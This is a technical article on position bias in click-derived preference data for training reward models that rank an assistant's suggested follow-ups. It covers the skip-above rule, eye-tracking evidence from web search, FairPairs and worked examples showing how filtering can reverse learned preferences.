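They also tried to simulate the result of many rounds of retraining, using real advertising logs from a Tencent search engine. They took the 1,000 ads with the highest click rates in the test data and deleted every training record that showed one of them in first position. Three neural networks trained on the remaining records underestimated how often users would click these ads. On a scale where 1 means that predictions match clicks, the networks scored 0.85, 0.76 and 0.74, even though they received each ad's position as an input.

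Some of this shortfall would have appeared anyway, because some of the ads chosen for high click rates in the test data were just lucky. But the shortfall shrank in all three networks when the researchers trained them to rely more on position, so position was probably part of the cause. In earlier trials, the researchers found no bias when they tested on a random sample of the same logs, but they did find it when they tested on later data, after the mix of ads and positions had changed.

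Zalando's ranking model puts popular products near the top, where they collect more clicks and become more popular still. Dzhoha and colleagues trained a version with each product's position as an input, then set that input to the same default for every product when ranking. In a live test lasting several weeks, the average popularity of the top six products fell by 5.7%. The share of the catalogue that accounted for the most popular tenth of interactions rose by 3.1%, so customers' attention was less concentrated. Engagement and financial results didn't change detectably.

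This is what one would expect if position had been giving popular products more prominence than their appeal justified. The evidence is indirect, though, because the test compared two models over one period and didn't follow either through repeated retraining. Lower popularity also doesn't prove that a ranking is better, since a random order lowered it by 48% in the offline tests and made the results much less relevant. The unchanged engagement suggests that the loop harmed customers little in the short run, at least at Zalando.

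## Keeping only clicks that passed over an earlier item

Position bias reaches the reward model through the pairs it is trained on, so the easiest remedy is to filter those pairs. The Cici and Qwen App teams both use the skip-above rule, which keeps a pair only when the unclicked item appeared above the clicked one. The idea is that a user who taps the second suggestion has probably read the first and rejected it.

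For a list with one click, the procedure is:

1. Find the position of the clicked item.
2. If it is the first position, discard the record.
3. Otherwise, write one pair for each item above the click, with the clicked item as the winner and the item above it as the loser.
4. Ignore every item below the click.

On the monstera list, with soil (A) on top, then watering (B), then rot (C), this gives:

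| Tap | Raw pairs | Pairs the rule keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A beats B, A beats C | None |
| B | B beats A, B beats C | B beats A |
| C | C beats A, C beats B | C beats A, C beats B |

A tap at position k yields k − 1 pairs, however long the list is. A tap on C therefore adds two pairs to the training data, a tap on B adds one, and a tap on A adds none. In the earlier example of 100 users with no preferences, 70 of the 200 raw pairs remain: 30 from the 30 taps on the middle suggestion and 40 from the 20 taps on the bottom one. The main objection to the rule is that the lower item wins all 70.

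The rule does two things that a developer could also do separately. It excludes taps on the first item and all items below a tap, and it labels the item that the user passed over as the loser. A developer who only wanted to exclude first-position taps could still record B as the winner over both A and C.

The raw pairs already include B's win over A, so the rule only deletes pairs from that set. But if a developer records a single pair per tap, and that pair has C as the loser, the rule makes A the loser instead.

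Excluding the other clicks shrinks the dataset and changes its mix, but requires no assumption about any user. Labeling a remaining click assumes that the user preferred the clicked item, B, to the earlier item, A. Most of the evidence for this assumption comes from web search.

### Where the rule came from

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims wanted to train search engines without paying experts to judge results. He inferred preferences between results from clicks, then used a support vector machine to fit a scoring formula to rank the preferred result in each pair above the other.

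Joachims and colleagues later credited that paper and an earlier one by William Cohen and two co-authors with the idea that an unclicked link is also evidence. Cohen's group discussed click data but ran its experiments on explicit judgments.

The 2005 eye-tracking paper calls the rule "Click > Skip Above" and defines it for pages with any number of clicks. Each clicked link is preferred to every unclicked link above it. If a user clicks the first, third and fifth of seven links, the third is preferred to the second, and the fifth to the second and fourth. The first link appears in no pair, because it has nothing above it and only an unclicked link can be the less preferred one.

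### How often the pairs agreed with judges

The Cornell researchers had clicks from students and rankings from separate judges, so they could check the pairs the rule produced. A pair counted only if the judge preferred one of the two results, and it was correct if the judge preferred the clicked one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the rate at which two judges agreed is a rough upper limit on the rule's accuracy.

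The researchers tested four other rules. One uses only the last click on a page. Another compares the clicked link only with the link directly above it. A third counts a link clicked later as better than one clicked earlier, and a fourth counts a clicked link as better than the unclicked link just below it. The number of pairs per search comes from the 2007 article by Joachims and colleagues.

| Rule | Pairs per search | First phase, Google's order | Second phase, all orders | Second phase, reversed order |
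| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between judges | – | 89.5% | 82.5% | – |
| Click beats all skipped links above | 1.37 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Same, last click only | 1.18 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| Click beats skipped link directly above | 0.37 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 0.20 | 67.2% | 46.9% | 28.6% |
| Click beats unclicked link directly below | 0.68 | 84.1% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

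In the first phase, the skip-above pairs were correct about four times in five, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. In the second phase, they matched the judges 0.6 points more often than the judges matched each other, but the margin of error was 4.4 points, so this doesn't show that clicks are better than judges. The judges also had a harder task in that phase, because they had to rank the results from a student's several searches on one question together. Both margins are probably too small, because they treat pairs from the same search as independent.

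The rule of preferring later clicks to earlier ones failed. When the results were shown in reverse order, the pairs it produced were wrong more often than right, though there were few pairs and the margin of error was 27.5 points. The researchers suspect that students who saw a bad results page read more of it before clicking, so their early clicks were already well informed.

The rule that compares a click with the link below it looks best in the first phase, but Google's ranking raises its score. Joachims and colleagues calculated that this rule would score 62.4% if students always clicked the top link, because Google tends to put the better of its top two results first. By the same arithmetic, the skip-above rule would score only 37.6% if students always clicked the second link. The skip-above rule therefore reached 80.8% even though Google's order tends to lower its score.

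Reversing the page order reverses this effect, so the fairest comparison tests each rule on the order that works against it. Under that test, skip-above scores 80.8% in the first phase (88.0% for the few students who saw Google's order in the second), and the link-below rule scores 70.0%. The 70.0% has a wide margin of error but is better than chance, so clicks carry some information about the next link down.

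The judges also ranked the web pages behind the links. Skip-above pairs agreed with those rankings 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. The students had chosen links from titles and extracts, so it makes sense that their clicks predicted which link looked promising slightly better than which page was good. A tap on a suggested edit or question is likewise better evidence of how promising the suggestion looked than of how good it was.

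These percentages leave out ties. The judges saw no difference between the top two results on 79 of the 199 second-phase pages in the original or swapped order. A tied pair isn't scored but still gets a label from the rule. Three follow-up questions that one language model wrote for one conversation may be close to tied more often than web results are, so four in five is probably too optimistic for an assistant. The study also graded pairs one at a time and didn't test what a model learns from all of them together.

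### Lists that nobody clicked

The skip-above rule yields no preferences from a page without a click, and about 40% of searches in the second phase had none. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Query Chains*, extended the approach to a series of searches with a similar aim. Someone who searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result has probably seen and rejected the top results of the first search.

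Joachims and colleagues tested this by treating the link clicked later as preferred over the top two links of the ignored page. The judges agreed with 84.2% of these pairs overall and 86.8% when the results were in reverse order. Rejecting a whole page and trying again seems to be strong evidence. A weaker version treated the later click as preferred over links the student had skipped on an earlier page where they clicked something else. Agreement then dropped to 54.6% in the reversed condition, within the margin of error of chance. Students could no longer see the skipped links when they made the later click.

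An assistant's developers can't copy this method directly. Each new question from the user changes the context for the next three suggestions, but the usual Bradley–Terry loss compares two suggestions for the same context. A suggested question about soil may have been good one turn ago but be useless now.

### The versions at Cici and Qwen App

Yin and colleagues keep only samples in which the tapped suggestion is not in first position, and treat the earlier suggestion as the loser. For a tap on the second suggestion, the loser is the first. A tap on the third has two earlier suggestions, and they write only of "the earlier-positioned suggestion", without specifying whether they use both or just one.

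Each of their 950,000 pairs contains one tapped and one ignored suggestion from the same interaction. They kept the pairs in chronological order and resampled them to balance languages and kinds of request. They don't report how many taps the rule discarded at Cici.

Zhang and colleagues pair the tapped suggestion separately with each unclicked suggestion above it, and label the tapped one as preferred. They exclude suggestions below the tap because the user may not have seen them. They also remove generic refresh-like options and options that don't continue the edit.

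They also report the cost:

| Step | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Left after cleaning and copying the images | 232,281 |
| Dropped: no usable suggestion above the tap | 102,491 |
| Dropped: other faults in the request, tap or intent | 1,040 |
| Left for making pairs | 128,750 |

The rule therefore discarded 44% of the records left after the other filters. Of the remaining 128,750, 84,429 gave one pair and 44,321 gave two, for a total of 173,071 pairs. The records with two pairs all come from taps on the third suggestion, the last in the list. They are about a third of the usable records but supply just over half of the pairs, so the people who tapped the third suggestion have the most influence on this reward model.

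The 44% includes taps on the second suggestion when the first was unusable, and taps on the third when neither of the others was usable, so it isn't the share of users who tapped the first suggestion. Some first-position taps may also be among the 1,040 records with other faults. First-position taps therefore made up at most 44.6% of the records at this stage, and the true share could be well below that. If position had no effect and the order was random, the share would be about a third, so these counts can't measure how strong the position bias at Qwen App is.

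The two teams also give different reasons for the rule. Yin and colleagues want to counter the extra taps on the first suggestion, which is a reason to distrust first-position taps. Zhang and colleagues base the rule on what the user has probably seen, which is a reason to ignore the items below a tap. An app could have one of these problems without the other. If everyone reads all three suggestions but trusts the first too much, only Yin and colleagues' reason applies. Zhang and colleagues add that their rule reduces position bias but can't eliminate it.

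### The same idea for votes

Developers also train reward models on votes, and a post's age can distort its vote count much as position distorts clicks. A Reddit comment posted in the morning has had longer to collect votes than one posted that afternoon, so comparing their scores would favor the older comment even if readers liked both equally.

Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* page describes a data set of 385,000 preferences that uses timing to deal with this. Each example has a Reddit post with a question or instruction, and two comments on it. The posts cover 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. The preferred comment is the one that was written later and still has the higher score.

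Suppose one comment appears at nine o'clock and has 40 points, and another appears at eleven and has 60. The later comment counts as the better one. If it had only 30 points, the pair would be unusable, because the older comment's lead could come from quality or just from being up longer.

According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the preferred comment must have more votes without having been visible for longer, which avoids a bias toward older posts. The paper contrasts this with ELI5, an earlier data set that doesn't use timestamps. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes its preferred and rejected comments directly from the SHP labels, so researchers still rely on the timing rule.

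Both rules keep a win only when the winner was at a disadvantage, because an advantage could explain the other wins. But the vote rule needs weaker assumptions about readers. It adds up votes from many people, and a missing vote doesn't have to mean rejection because a reader can vote for both comments. The skip-above rule counts one person's single tap as a rejection of the earlier item they passed over.

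Timing isn't a perfect guide to exposure either. Reddit often lists popular comments near the top, so a later comment that gets a few quick votes may reach more readers than an older one further down.

### Do people read in display order?

The skip-above rule relies on assumptions about what users read and why they move on. The simplest assumption is that they start at the top, and on average the students using Google did. They usually reached the first two results within their first two or three fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), then reached the third after a clear gap.

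That is an average over a list of ten results, each several lines long. But a user may take in three suggestions of a few words each almost at once, or notice a familiar word in the third before reading the first. Even in the Google study, students may have picked up more through peripheral vision than the eye tracker was set up to count, as Joachims and colleagues mention.

On a phone, the last suggestion may be closest to the text box and the user's thumb. If some users start there, the item they passed over is below the one they tapped, and the skip-above rule marks the wrong item as rejected.

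### Has the user seen everything above the click?

The label reflects a choice only if the user saw the item they didn't click. The eye tracker checks this directly, and the table shows how often students had looked at other results before clicking.

| Clicked result | Had looked at the top result | Had looked at the one directly above | Had looked at the one directly below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
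| Second | 76% | 76% | 48% |
| Third | 74% | 83% | 48% |
| Fourth | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| Fifth | 55% | 64% | 18% |

Students had usually looked at the result directly above the one they clicked, but the further down they clicked, the less likely they were to have looked at the top result. Nearly half had no recorded look at the first result before clicking the fifth, yet the rule counts the first as having lost to the fifth.

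The tracker missed about one in ten looks at the second result before students clicked it. If it missed looks at the top result equally often, the true figure in the first row is about 84%. In about one pair in six, the student would still have clicked the second result without having looked at the first.

Oddly, this didn't noticeably hurt the pairs. In the first phase, pairs comparing a clicked link with a skipped link further up agreed with the judges 80.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for pairs using the link directly above, and Joachims and colleagues found no significant difference. One possible reason is that students tend to click good results, and a good result will often be better than one they never saw. If so, a pair can have the right label even when the student never compared the two results, and high agreement with judges doesn't prove that users read everything above the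 click.

This assumption is safer for three short suggestions, because at most two items are above a tap and both are usually on the screen. It would be less safe for Baidu's longer list, which has eight suggestions, because a tap on the last would make the seven above it losers.

### Does passing over an item mean judging it worse?

Suppose our gardener did read the soil question before tapping the watering one. She may have found it dull, in which case the label is right. Or she may have already bought her soil, in which case the label is right for her but would be wrong for most people with a new monstera. With enough users, cases like this should average out.

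She may also have wanted both answers and started with watering. On a search page, she could come back and click the other link, and the rule would then drop the pair because it never counts a clicked link as the loser. In the assistant, her tap leads to a new answer and usually to new suggestions, so the log has no second tap on soil, and the rule still counts soil as the loser.

Joachims and colleagues found that in the first phase of their study of students' clicks, skip-above pairs from clicks other than the last on the page were correct only 67.1% of the time, probably because students made some early clicks hastily and returned to the page to try again. With search data, developers can keep only the last click, but where a user gets one tap, they can't tell hasty taps from considered ones.

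There is also a tension in how Yin and colleagues treat clicks. They assume a click tells them nothing about the quality of the other suggestions when they build fine-tuning data, but they treat the earlier suggestion as one the user disfavored when they build pairs for the reward model. The two can be consistent if a pair means only that the user liked the clicked suggestion more than the earlier one, which could still be good. But then the user must have compared the two, and someone who accepts the first suggestion that is good enough has only turned down one and later accepted the other.

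The skip-above rule closely fits the cascade model, in which users read down the list and reject each item until they click one. A user who behaves this way preferred the clicked item to the rejected ones at that moment.

Trust bias can even make the individual label more convincing. If people favor the top suggestion for its position, someone who taps the second must have liked it enough to overcome that advantage. Joachims and colleagues make this argument for their rule, which produces a pair only when the user has decided not to trust the search engine's order.

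### Are the items below the click unseen?

The last column of the eye-tracking table shows that this was often false even on Google. Students looked at the next result down before about half of their clicks on the second, third and fourth results. The figure fell to 18% only for clicks on the fifth result, near the point where they had to start scrolling.

If the assumption is false, the labels that the rule keeps are just as accurate, because they depend on what the user did with the items above. But there is less reason to discard the other pairs, since some of them record comparisons that the user did make.

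This assumption is the most likely to fail when three suggestions are visible at once. Someone who reads all three and taps A has chosen it over B and C, but the rule discards that tap. If they tap B instead, the rule ignores that they also turned down C. At Qwen App, some of the 102,491 discarded records were probably choices of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite the Google study to support their claim about what users see, but the list in that study was much longer and part of it was off the screen.

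So the condition that makes it safer to assume users saw the items above a tap also makes it harder to assume they missed the items below. If everyone reads all three suggestions, inattention doesn't cause the extra taps on the first one, and the remaining reason for the rule is the Cici team's worry that users favor the first item anyway. If many users stop at the first good suggestion, they don't read the items below the one they tap, even though those items are in plain view.

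An app that shows its suggestions in a row running off the edge of the screen is closer to the conditions of the Google study. The user has to swipe past the first two suggestions to reach the third, so if they tap the first, the third may never have appeared on the screen.

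## Why filtered labels always contradict the displayed order

Suppose 100 monstera owners see the soil question above the watering question. Seventy want to know about soil and tap that question. The other 30 want to know about watering, so they skip the soil question and tap the one below it. The skip-above rule discards the 70 taps on soil and turns the 30 taps on watering into pairs that all rank watering above soil. Each label is correct for the user who made the tap, but a reward model trained on these pairs learns that owners prefer the watering question, even though 70 of the 100 preferred the soil question.

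Radlinski and Joachims described the general problem in 2006, in the paper that reports their arXiv experiment. In every pair the rule keeps, the winner appeared below the loser. Reversing the displayed list therefore satisfies every label, whatever users prefer, which makes the labels hard to use as training data. Radlinski and Joachims write that an algorithm trained on the clicks from Joachims's 2002 paper "tends to learn to reverse any presented ranking."

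A search engine's ranking formula can use a result's old rank as an input, so it can learn directly to reverse the old order. A reward model doesn't receive positions, so it can reverse the order only by favoring whatever wording or subjects tend to appear lower down. The damage therefore depends on how consistently they appear there.

### The same two questions with the filter

We can apply the objection to the invented two-question example from earlier, with a true gap of 1 and an offset difference of 1.5. Under these assumptions, users would tap B (watering) rather than A (soil) 92% of the time when B comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second.

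The filter keeps only taps on the second question. When B is second, 38% of users tap it, and each of those taps gives a win for B. When A is second, only 8% tap it, and each gives a win for A. If the order is random, the two cases are equally common, so B wins about five kept pairs for every one that A wins. The learned gap is

log[sigmoid(−0.5) / sigmoid(−2.5)] = 2 + log[(1 + e^−2.5) / (1 + e^−0.5)] = 1.60.

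The raw pairs gave 0.62 in the same situation. The filter therefore replaces a gap that is too small with one that is too large, and keeps only 23% of the taps.

For a true gap d and an offset difference b, the learned gap with random order is

2d + log[(1 + e^−(b+d)) / (1 + e^−(b−d))].

Without position bias (b = 0), this equals d, the true gap. It approaches 2d as the bias grows, because a strong bias makes second-place taps rare, and the probability of a rare event nearly equals its odds. Those odds are e^(d−b) for B and e^(−d−b) for A, so their ratio is e^(2d).

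An exaggerated gap does little harm if its sign is right, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation cancels most of the exaggeration. Losing taps to the filter doesn't matter much either, because the remaining pairs are more one-sided. A developer needs about 44 displays with the raw pairs, and about 40 with the filter, to get a result two standard errors away from a 50–50 split.

Filtered labels can favor the wrong item when the display order isn't random. Suppose B comes first in 900 of 1,000 displays. Users tap A in 68 of the 900 displays where it comes second, and B in 38 of the 100 where it comes second. A wins the kept pairs 68 to 38, although users prefer B. In the formula, the uneven order adds log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, to the 1.60, which leaves a learned gap of −0.59.

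| How often B comes first | Taps the filter keeps | Learned gap, raw pairs | Learned gap, filtered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 8% | 2.5 | A ahead, without limit |
| 90% of the time | 11% | 1.90 | −0.59 |
| 65% of the time | 18% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time, at random | 23% | 0.62 | 1.60 |
| Never | 38% | −0.5 | B ahead, without limit |

The filtered gap changes sign once B comes first more than about 83% of the time. This threshold falls as position bias weakens, to 77% with an offset difference of 0.5 and 73% with no position bias. So the filter fails when the app is good at putting the better suggestion first, which is when the raw pairs rank the two questions correctly.

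In the top and bottom rows, the same question wins every kept pair. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the size of the gap depends only on when training stops. The log still contains evidence of preference, because 38% of users pass over A to reach B and only 8% pass over B to reach A. But with a fixed order, the labels carry no information about appeal, because each pair records only which question won.

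Testing on held-out pairs won't expose the error if the same filter selected them. When B is shown first 90% of the time, a reward model that wrongly prefers A matches 64% of the held-out labels, while one that correctly prefers B matches 36%. A program that always picks the lower suggestion would match all of them.

A model trained only on the discarded first-place taps would have an equal error in the opposite direction. In the 90% case, it would learn a gap of 2.59, while the kept taps give −0.59. The average of the two is the true gap, 1. In this two-question model, the average equals the true gap for any mix of the two orders and any offset.

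### When wording predicts position

The same reversal can affect a whole kind of suggestion. In the earlier example, the generator put the short question above the long one 80% of the time, and the raw pairs made short questions score 0.8 too high. With the filter, the long question is preferred in 80% of the kept pairs, because it is the lower one in 80% of displays and users tap either question equally often from second place. The model then scores long questions log 4 (1.39) higher.

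The filter reverses the error and makes it larger. The 1.39 also doesn't depend on the strength of the position bias. If users had no position bias, the raw pairs would correctly show no difference between short and long questions, but the filtered pairs would still give 1.39. A developer who filters without first checking for position bias can therefore introduce an error.

Small regularities in the order matter less, but they can still outweigh weak preferences. If one kind of suggestion comes first 55% of the time, the filter lowers its score by 0.2. That hardly affects a true gap of 1, but it can reverse a true gap of 0.1, at which users would choose the better kind 52.5% of the time without position bias. With the usual offset difference of 1.5, the filtered gap changes sign once the better kind comes first more than 54% of the time. Suggestions written by one model for one conversation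 may often have gaps about this small.

If language models tend to list the most obvious follow-up question first, a reward model trained on filtered pairs would overrate the less obvious ones. The Reddit preference data has a similar weakness. The later comment wins every pair, so anything that marks a comment as late, such as a reference to earlier replies, looks like a reason to prefer it.

When an app sorts by score, training on raw pairs can preserve a wrong order, while training on filtered pairs can make the order alternate. If the app always shows B first, the filtered labels favor A, so the app moves A to the top and the next round of labels favors B. Training on equal numbers of displays from both rounds would balance the order and bring the learned gap back to 1.60.

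### Users for whom the filter is exact

When the order is random, the filter gives the right answer for users who follow the cascade model. These users read from the top and tap the first suggestion that appeals to them. A suggestion's appeal is the chance that a user who reads it taps it. In this example, B has an appeal of 0.5 and A has an appeal of 0.2.

To tap B in second place, the user must reject A and accept B, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. To tap A in second place, the user must reject B and accept A, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. B therefore wins the kept pairs 4 to 1. This matches the ratio of their odds, since an appeal of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 and an appeal of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4.

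This works for any two appeals. If the scores are the logarithms of the odds, the Bradley–Terry model fits the filtered pairs exactly, with no position effect. It also works for longer lists, because swapping two suggestions doesn't change the others that the user has to reject on the way down. In this example, the raw pairs give B a lead of only 3 to 1.

The result is fairly robust to small changes in user behavior. If 30% of users skip the first suggestion without reading it, B's lead falls to 3.3 to 1. If users trust the top suggestion enough to double its odds of a tap, the lead rises to 5 to 1. B is still correctly ahead in both cases.

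A regular order does more harm than either change. If B comes first 90% of the time, the ratio of 4 shrinks to 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, and the reward model prefers A. The preference reverses once B comes first more than 80% of the time. These users behave exactly as the rule assumes, so a developer can't answer the objection just by showing that people read from top to bottom.

### What the filter leaves out

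The top suggestion in a list can only lose filtered pairs, and the bottom one can only win them. In the earlier example of 100 users with no preferences, the top suggestion has no wins and 50 losses in the kept pairs, the middle one has 30 wins and 20 losses, and the bottom one has 40 wins and no losses. This evens out if every suggestion spends equal time in each position. But if an app always puts its best suggestion first, the training data leaves out every time a user chose that suggestion and keeps only the times a user passed over it.

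The filter also selects users, because someone who always taps the first suggestion contributes no pairs. This helps if the person taps without reading, since those taps don't reflect what they like, but it is a problem if people who always tap the first suggestion want different things from people who read on.

Suppose half of all monstera owners are beginners who tap whichever question comes first, and the rest are experienced growers who read both questions and tap the one they want. The soil question would be more useful to 80% of the beginners but only 30% of the experienced growers, so it is the better question for 55% of users. If the order is random, all the filtered pairs come from experienced growers, and the watering question wins 70% of them. The reward model then scores the watering question higher.

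The raw pairs also give the wrong result, though less strongly. Beginners' taps split evenly and dilute the experienced growers' preference, so watering wins 60% of the raw pairs. Random order can't fix this for either method, because the beginners' taps don't show which question they would have found more useful.

### Swapping neighbors at random

Radlinski and Joachims proposed to keep the lower-item clicks and change the display instead. Their method, FairPairs, makes sure that each of two neighboring results appears above the other equally often. It works as follows:

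1. Take the list in its original order.
2. Toss a coin to decide how to pair neighbors: first with second, third with fourth and so on, or leave the first alone and pair second with third, fourth with fifth and so on.
3. Swap the two results in each pair with a probability of 50%, independently of the other pairs.
4. Display the list and record the clicks.
5. Whenever a user clicks the lower result of a pair, count one vote for it over the result just above.

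No result moves more than one place, so users still see almost the original ranking. Clicks on the upper result of a pair don't count. Radlinski and Joachims found that these clicks seem to have most of the same properties as clicks on the lower one, but left them out because users are less likely to look at the result just below a click than at the one just above.

With three suggestions, half of the users would see soil, watering, rot. A quarter would see watering first, and a quarter would see rot second. Rot never appears above soil, so the method doesn't compare those two directly. The skip-above rule would still produce a pair for them whenever a user tapped rot, and all of those pairs would favor rot. A developer who swaps neighbors but keeps the old filter would still have part of the problem. Shuffling all three suggestions would avoid it.

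The method makes two assumptions about users. One is that their clicks depend only on how relevant the results are, not on which results they are. A user who skips a page because they already know it breaks this assumption, and so does a gardener who skips the soil question because she has already bought soil.

The other assumption is that making the lower result more relevant raises its chance of a click by more than making the result above it more relevant would. This holds automatically when a more relevant upper result reduces clicks on the lower one, as it does with cascade users, who stop at a good upper result. But a more relevant upper result can also increase clicks on the lower one, because a very poor upper result may put people off the rest of the list.

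The cascade example shows how the proof works. When B is shown below A, it gets a click with probability 0.40. Replacing B with a result as weak as A lowers the click probability in the lower position to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Then replacing the upper result with one as good as B lowers it further, to 0.10. Together, the two replacements amount to swapping A and B. If the second replacement had raised the probability, B would still be more likely than A to get a click in the lower position, as long as the rise was smaller than the first drop.

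From this, Radlinski and Joachims prove that a result is more relevant than its neighbor exactly when users click it more often in the lower position than they click its neighbor there. The proof also requires that the surrounding results not depend on the order within the pair, which the independent coin tosses guarantee. The theorem establishes which result is more relevant, but not by how much. That is enough to sort a list, but a reward model also uses the sizes of the gaps. In the two-question example, FairPairs gives the same 1.60 as filtering with random order.

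A second theorem gives conditions under which an algorithm that violates as few votes as possible will return the perfect ranking. Such a ranking must exist, no two results can be equally relevant, and every pair must have appeared in both orders about equally often. The measured click rates must also be accurate to within a quarter of the smallest difference between any pair's two true rates. An assistant that writes new suggestions each time can't meet these conditions directly, because hardly any pair appears twice.

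### The test on arXiv

Radlinski and Joachims ran FairPairs on their arXiv search engine, which covered about 350,000 papers. Over about three months, they recorded 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. After the random swaps, the engine also exchanged the fiftieth result with one of the top eight, which created pairs where the researchers could be fairly sure which result was worse.

The drop in clicks below the fiftieth result, described earlier, could have violated the second assumption, but at this search engine the drop was small enough for the assumption to hold.

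The fiftieth result also drew fewer clicks from the lower position than the original top five did, as the theorem predicts, but this was an easy test. A harder test compared only results that were adjacent in the original ranking. For the first and second results and the second and third combined, the originally higher result drew significantly more clicks from the lower position than its neighbor did. These clicks therefore supported the engine's own order, which skip-above labels on an unshuffled list can never do.

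The Cornell students' clicks on Google also fit the theory. Students were more likely to click the lower of two neighboring results when judges had rated it the better one, and the difference was significant for five of the nine pairs of positions. That study didn't use FairPairs, so the result supports FairPairs' premise about users but doesn't test the method.

### Stopping the reversal during training

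A developer who can't change the display can instead limit what the model learns from the labels. Radlinski and Joachims had already done this in their 2005 paper on query chains, where they trained a new ranking for the Cornell University library's search engine. They noticed that in almost all their labels, the preferred result was displayed below the other one, so reversing the old ranking would be "a trivial and undesirable solution."

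Their formula used 28 yes-or-no inputs for a page's old rank, such as whether it was first, whether it was in the top two, and so on up to the top 100. All 28 are yes for a page in first place, while only one is yes for a page in hundredth place. Negative weights on these inputs would push pages that had ranked high to the bottom. The researchers therefore required each of these weights to be at least 1, which gave the old first result a lead of at least 27 points over the hundredth from these inputs.

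The formula could still move a page up by learning that it suited a particular search word. But the training method penalises large weights, so overcoming a big head start took a lot of evidence. The constraint reflects a reasonable belief that a search engine's higher results are usually better unless users show otherwise.

They trained the formula on 120,134 preferences and compared it with the original ranking on about 1,200 live queries by mixing results from both. Users clicked more of the new ranking's results on 32% of queries and more of the old one's on 20%, a statistically significant difference. So labels that nearly all oppose the displayed order can still improve a ranking. However, the formula also learned from preferences between results of successive searches. The live test also didn't include a version without the constraints, so it doesn't show how much the constraints helped.

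A reward model that reads one suggestion at a time has no weight for old rank, so a developer can't copy this constraint directly. Another option is to add pairs in which a clicked item beats one drawn at random from a much larger set of candidates. In search, most of those candidates rank below the clicked result, so the extra pairs mostly support the old order. An assistant that generates only three to six suggestions has few candidates to draw from.

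Radlinski and Joachims also used some labels that confirm the displayed order. They counted the first result as better than the second when a user clicked the first but not the second. Judges agreed with 63.4% of these labels, with a margin of error of 16.5 points, so the accuracy is very uncertain. With two suggestions and one tap, adding these labels to the skip-above pairs recreates the raw pairs. This prevents the reversal but brings back the position bias the filter was meant to remove.

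### The order at Cici and Qwen App

For both deployed assistants, it matters whether each kind of suggestion appears above the others as often as below them. Cici's generator writes an ordered list, and Yin and colleagues don't mention shuffling when they describe how they built the preference pairs. They balanced the data by language and type of request, but that doesn't balance the order of suggestions within a list.

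Cici's first version prompted a language model for three different follow-up questions, numbered 1 to 3. The output format didn't require the best one first, so the order may have come from the model's writing habits. If the app displayed the list as written, the calculation above suggests that the filter lowered the scores of whatever the model tended to write first. The size of the effect depends on how much the first suggestions differed from the others. The team could test for such differences by training a small model to predict a suggestion's position from its text. If that model does no better than chance, the reward model probably can't learn the reversal either.

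Whether the Qwen App's random draw resolves the objection depends on the display order, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. If that order is also random, the filter should give the right sign, but the problem of which users it selects would remain.

If the app instead keeps the generator's order, the random draw changes which suggestions appear together but never which of two is higher. The generator's first suggestion could never win a filtered pair because it would always be at the top, and the sixth could never lose one because it would always be at the bottom. The second would be at the top in 60% of its appearances, but only because the first was absent. Every label would favor the suggestion the generator wrote later, just as if there had been no draw.

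The order also affects how to read a result from Zhang and colleagues, who used position-aware click pairs to compare three kinds of suggestion with a pool of fixed templates. Suggestions that referred to something in the image won 56.7% of their pairs, those that introduced something new won 55.1%, and generic ones won 55.2%. If the order were random, these figures would suggest that users mildly preferred all three kinds to the templates. But in the two-question model, users with no preference would produce the same 56.7% if the suggestions that referred to the image appeared below the templates 56.7% of the time.

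## What filtering changed in deployed reward models

Of the teams discussed so far, only Zhang and colleagues at Qwen App have reported training reward models both with and without the skip-above rule. They trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 51,900 pairs each, one on filtered pairs and the other on unfiltered pairs. On pairs held out from training, the model trained on filtered pairs gave the clicked suggestion the higher score 69.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the other model and 50% for guessing.

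The researchers conclude that this comparison isolates the benefit of accounting for display position. It holds the number of pairs and the network size fixed. A seven-point gap is also too large to be chance if the test set had anything like the 8,670 pairs in the team's main validation set. But the paper doesn't make clear whether both models were evaluated on the same test set, which affects what the result means.

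### Filtered pairs can be easier to predict

If the team tested each model on pairs made by the same rule as its training data, accuracy could rise without any improvement in the model. For example, suppose two questions are shown in random order, with a true gap of 0.575 and an offset difference of 0.85. A reward model that always ranks the better question first would agree with 61.9% of the raw pairs and 69.0% of the filtered ones, which are the two Qwen App figures.

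In 200 displays, 100 in each order, this model gets about 124 raw pairs right and 76 wrong. Most of the wrong pairs come from users who tapped the weaker question when it was on top. The filter deletes every first-place tap, which removes 75% of the wrong pairs but only 65% of the right ones.

It's easy to match two results with two adjustable numbers, so the example doesn't show that this happened at Qwen App. But an offset difference of 0.85 is not unusual, since it lies between the 0.5 in the made-up 50–30–20 split and the 1.6 in the Cornell students' clicks.

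If both models were tested on filtered pairs, the one trained on filtered pairs had an advantage, because the lower suggestion won every pair in both its training data and the test. The 61.9% scored by the model trained on raw pairs would then be a fairly good result, since a model that had mainly learned to favor whatever usually comes first would score below 50% on that test.

The result would be most impressive if both models were tested on raw pairs, because the model trained on filtered data would then have predicted raw labels better than a model trained on raw labels.

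### Why click accuracy can't detect the bias

Testing both models on the same data wouldn't show whether the filter removed position bias, because the test labels also come from biased clicks. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which users don't care about question length but raw pairs favor short questions and filtered pairs favor long ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on raw pairs | Accuracy on filtered pairs | Accuracy on raw pairs from shuffled lists |
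| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pairs | 69% | 20% | 50% |
| Filtered pairs | 31% | 80% | 50% |

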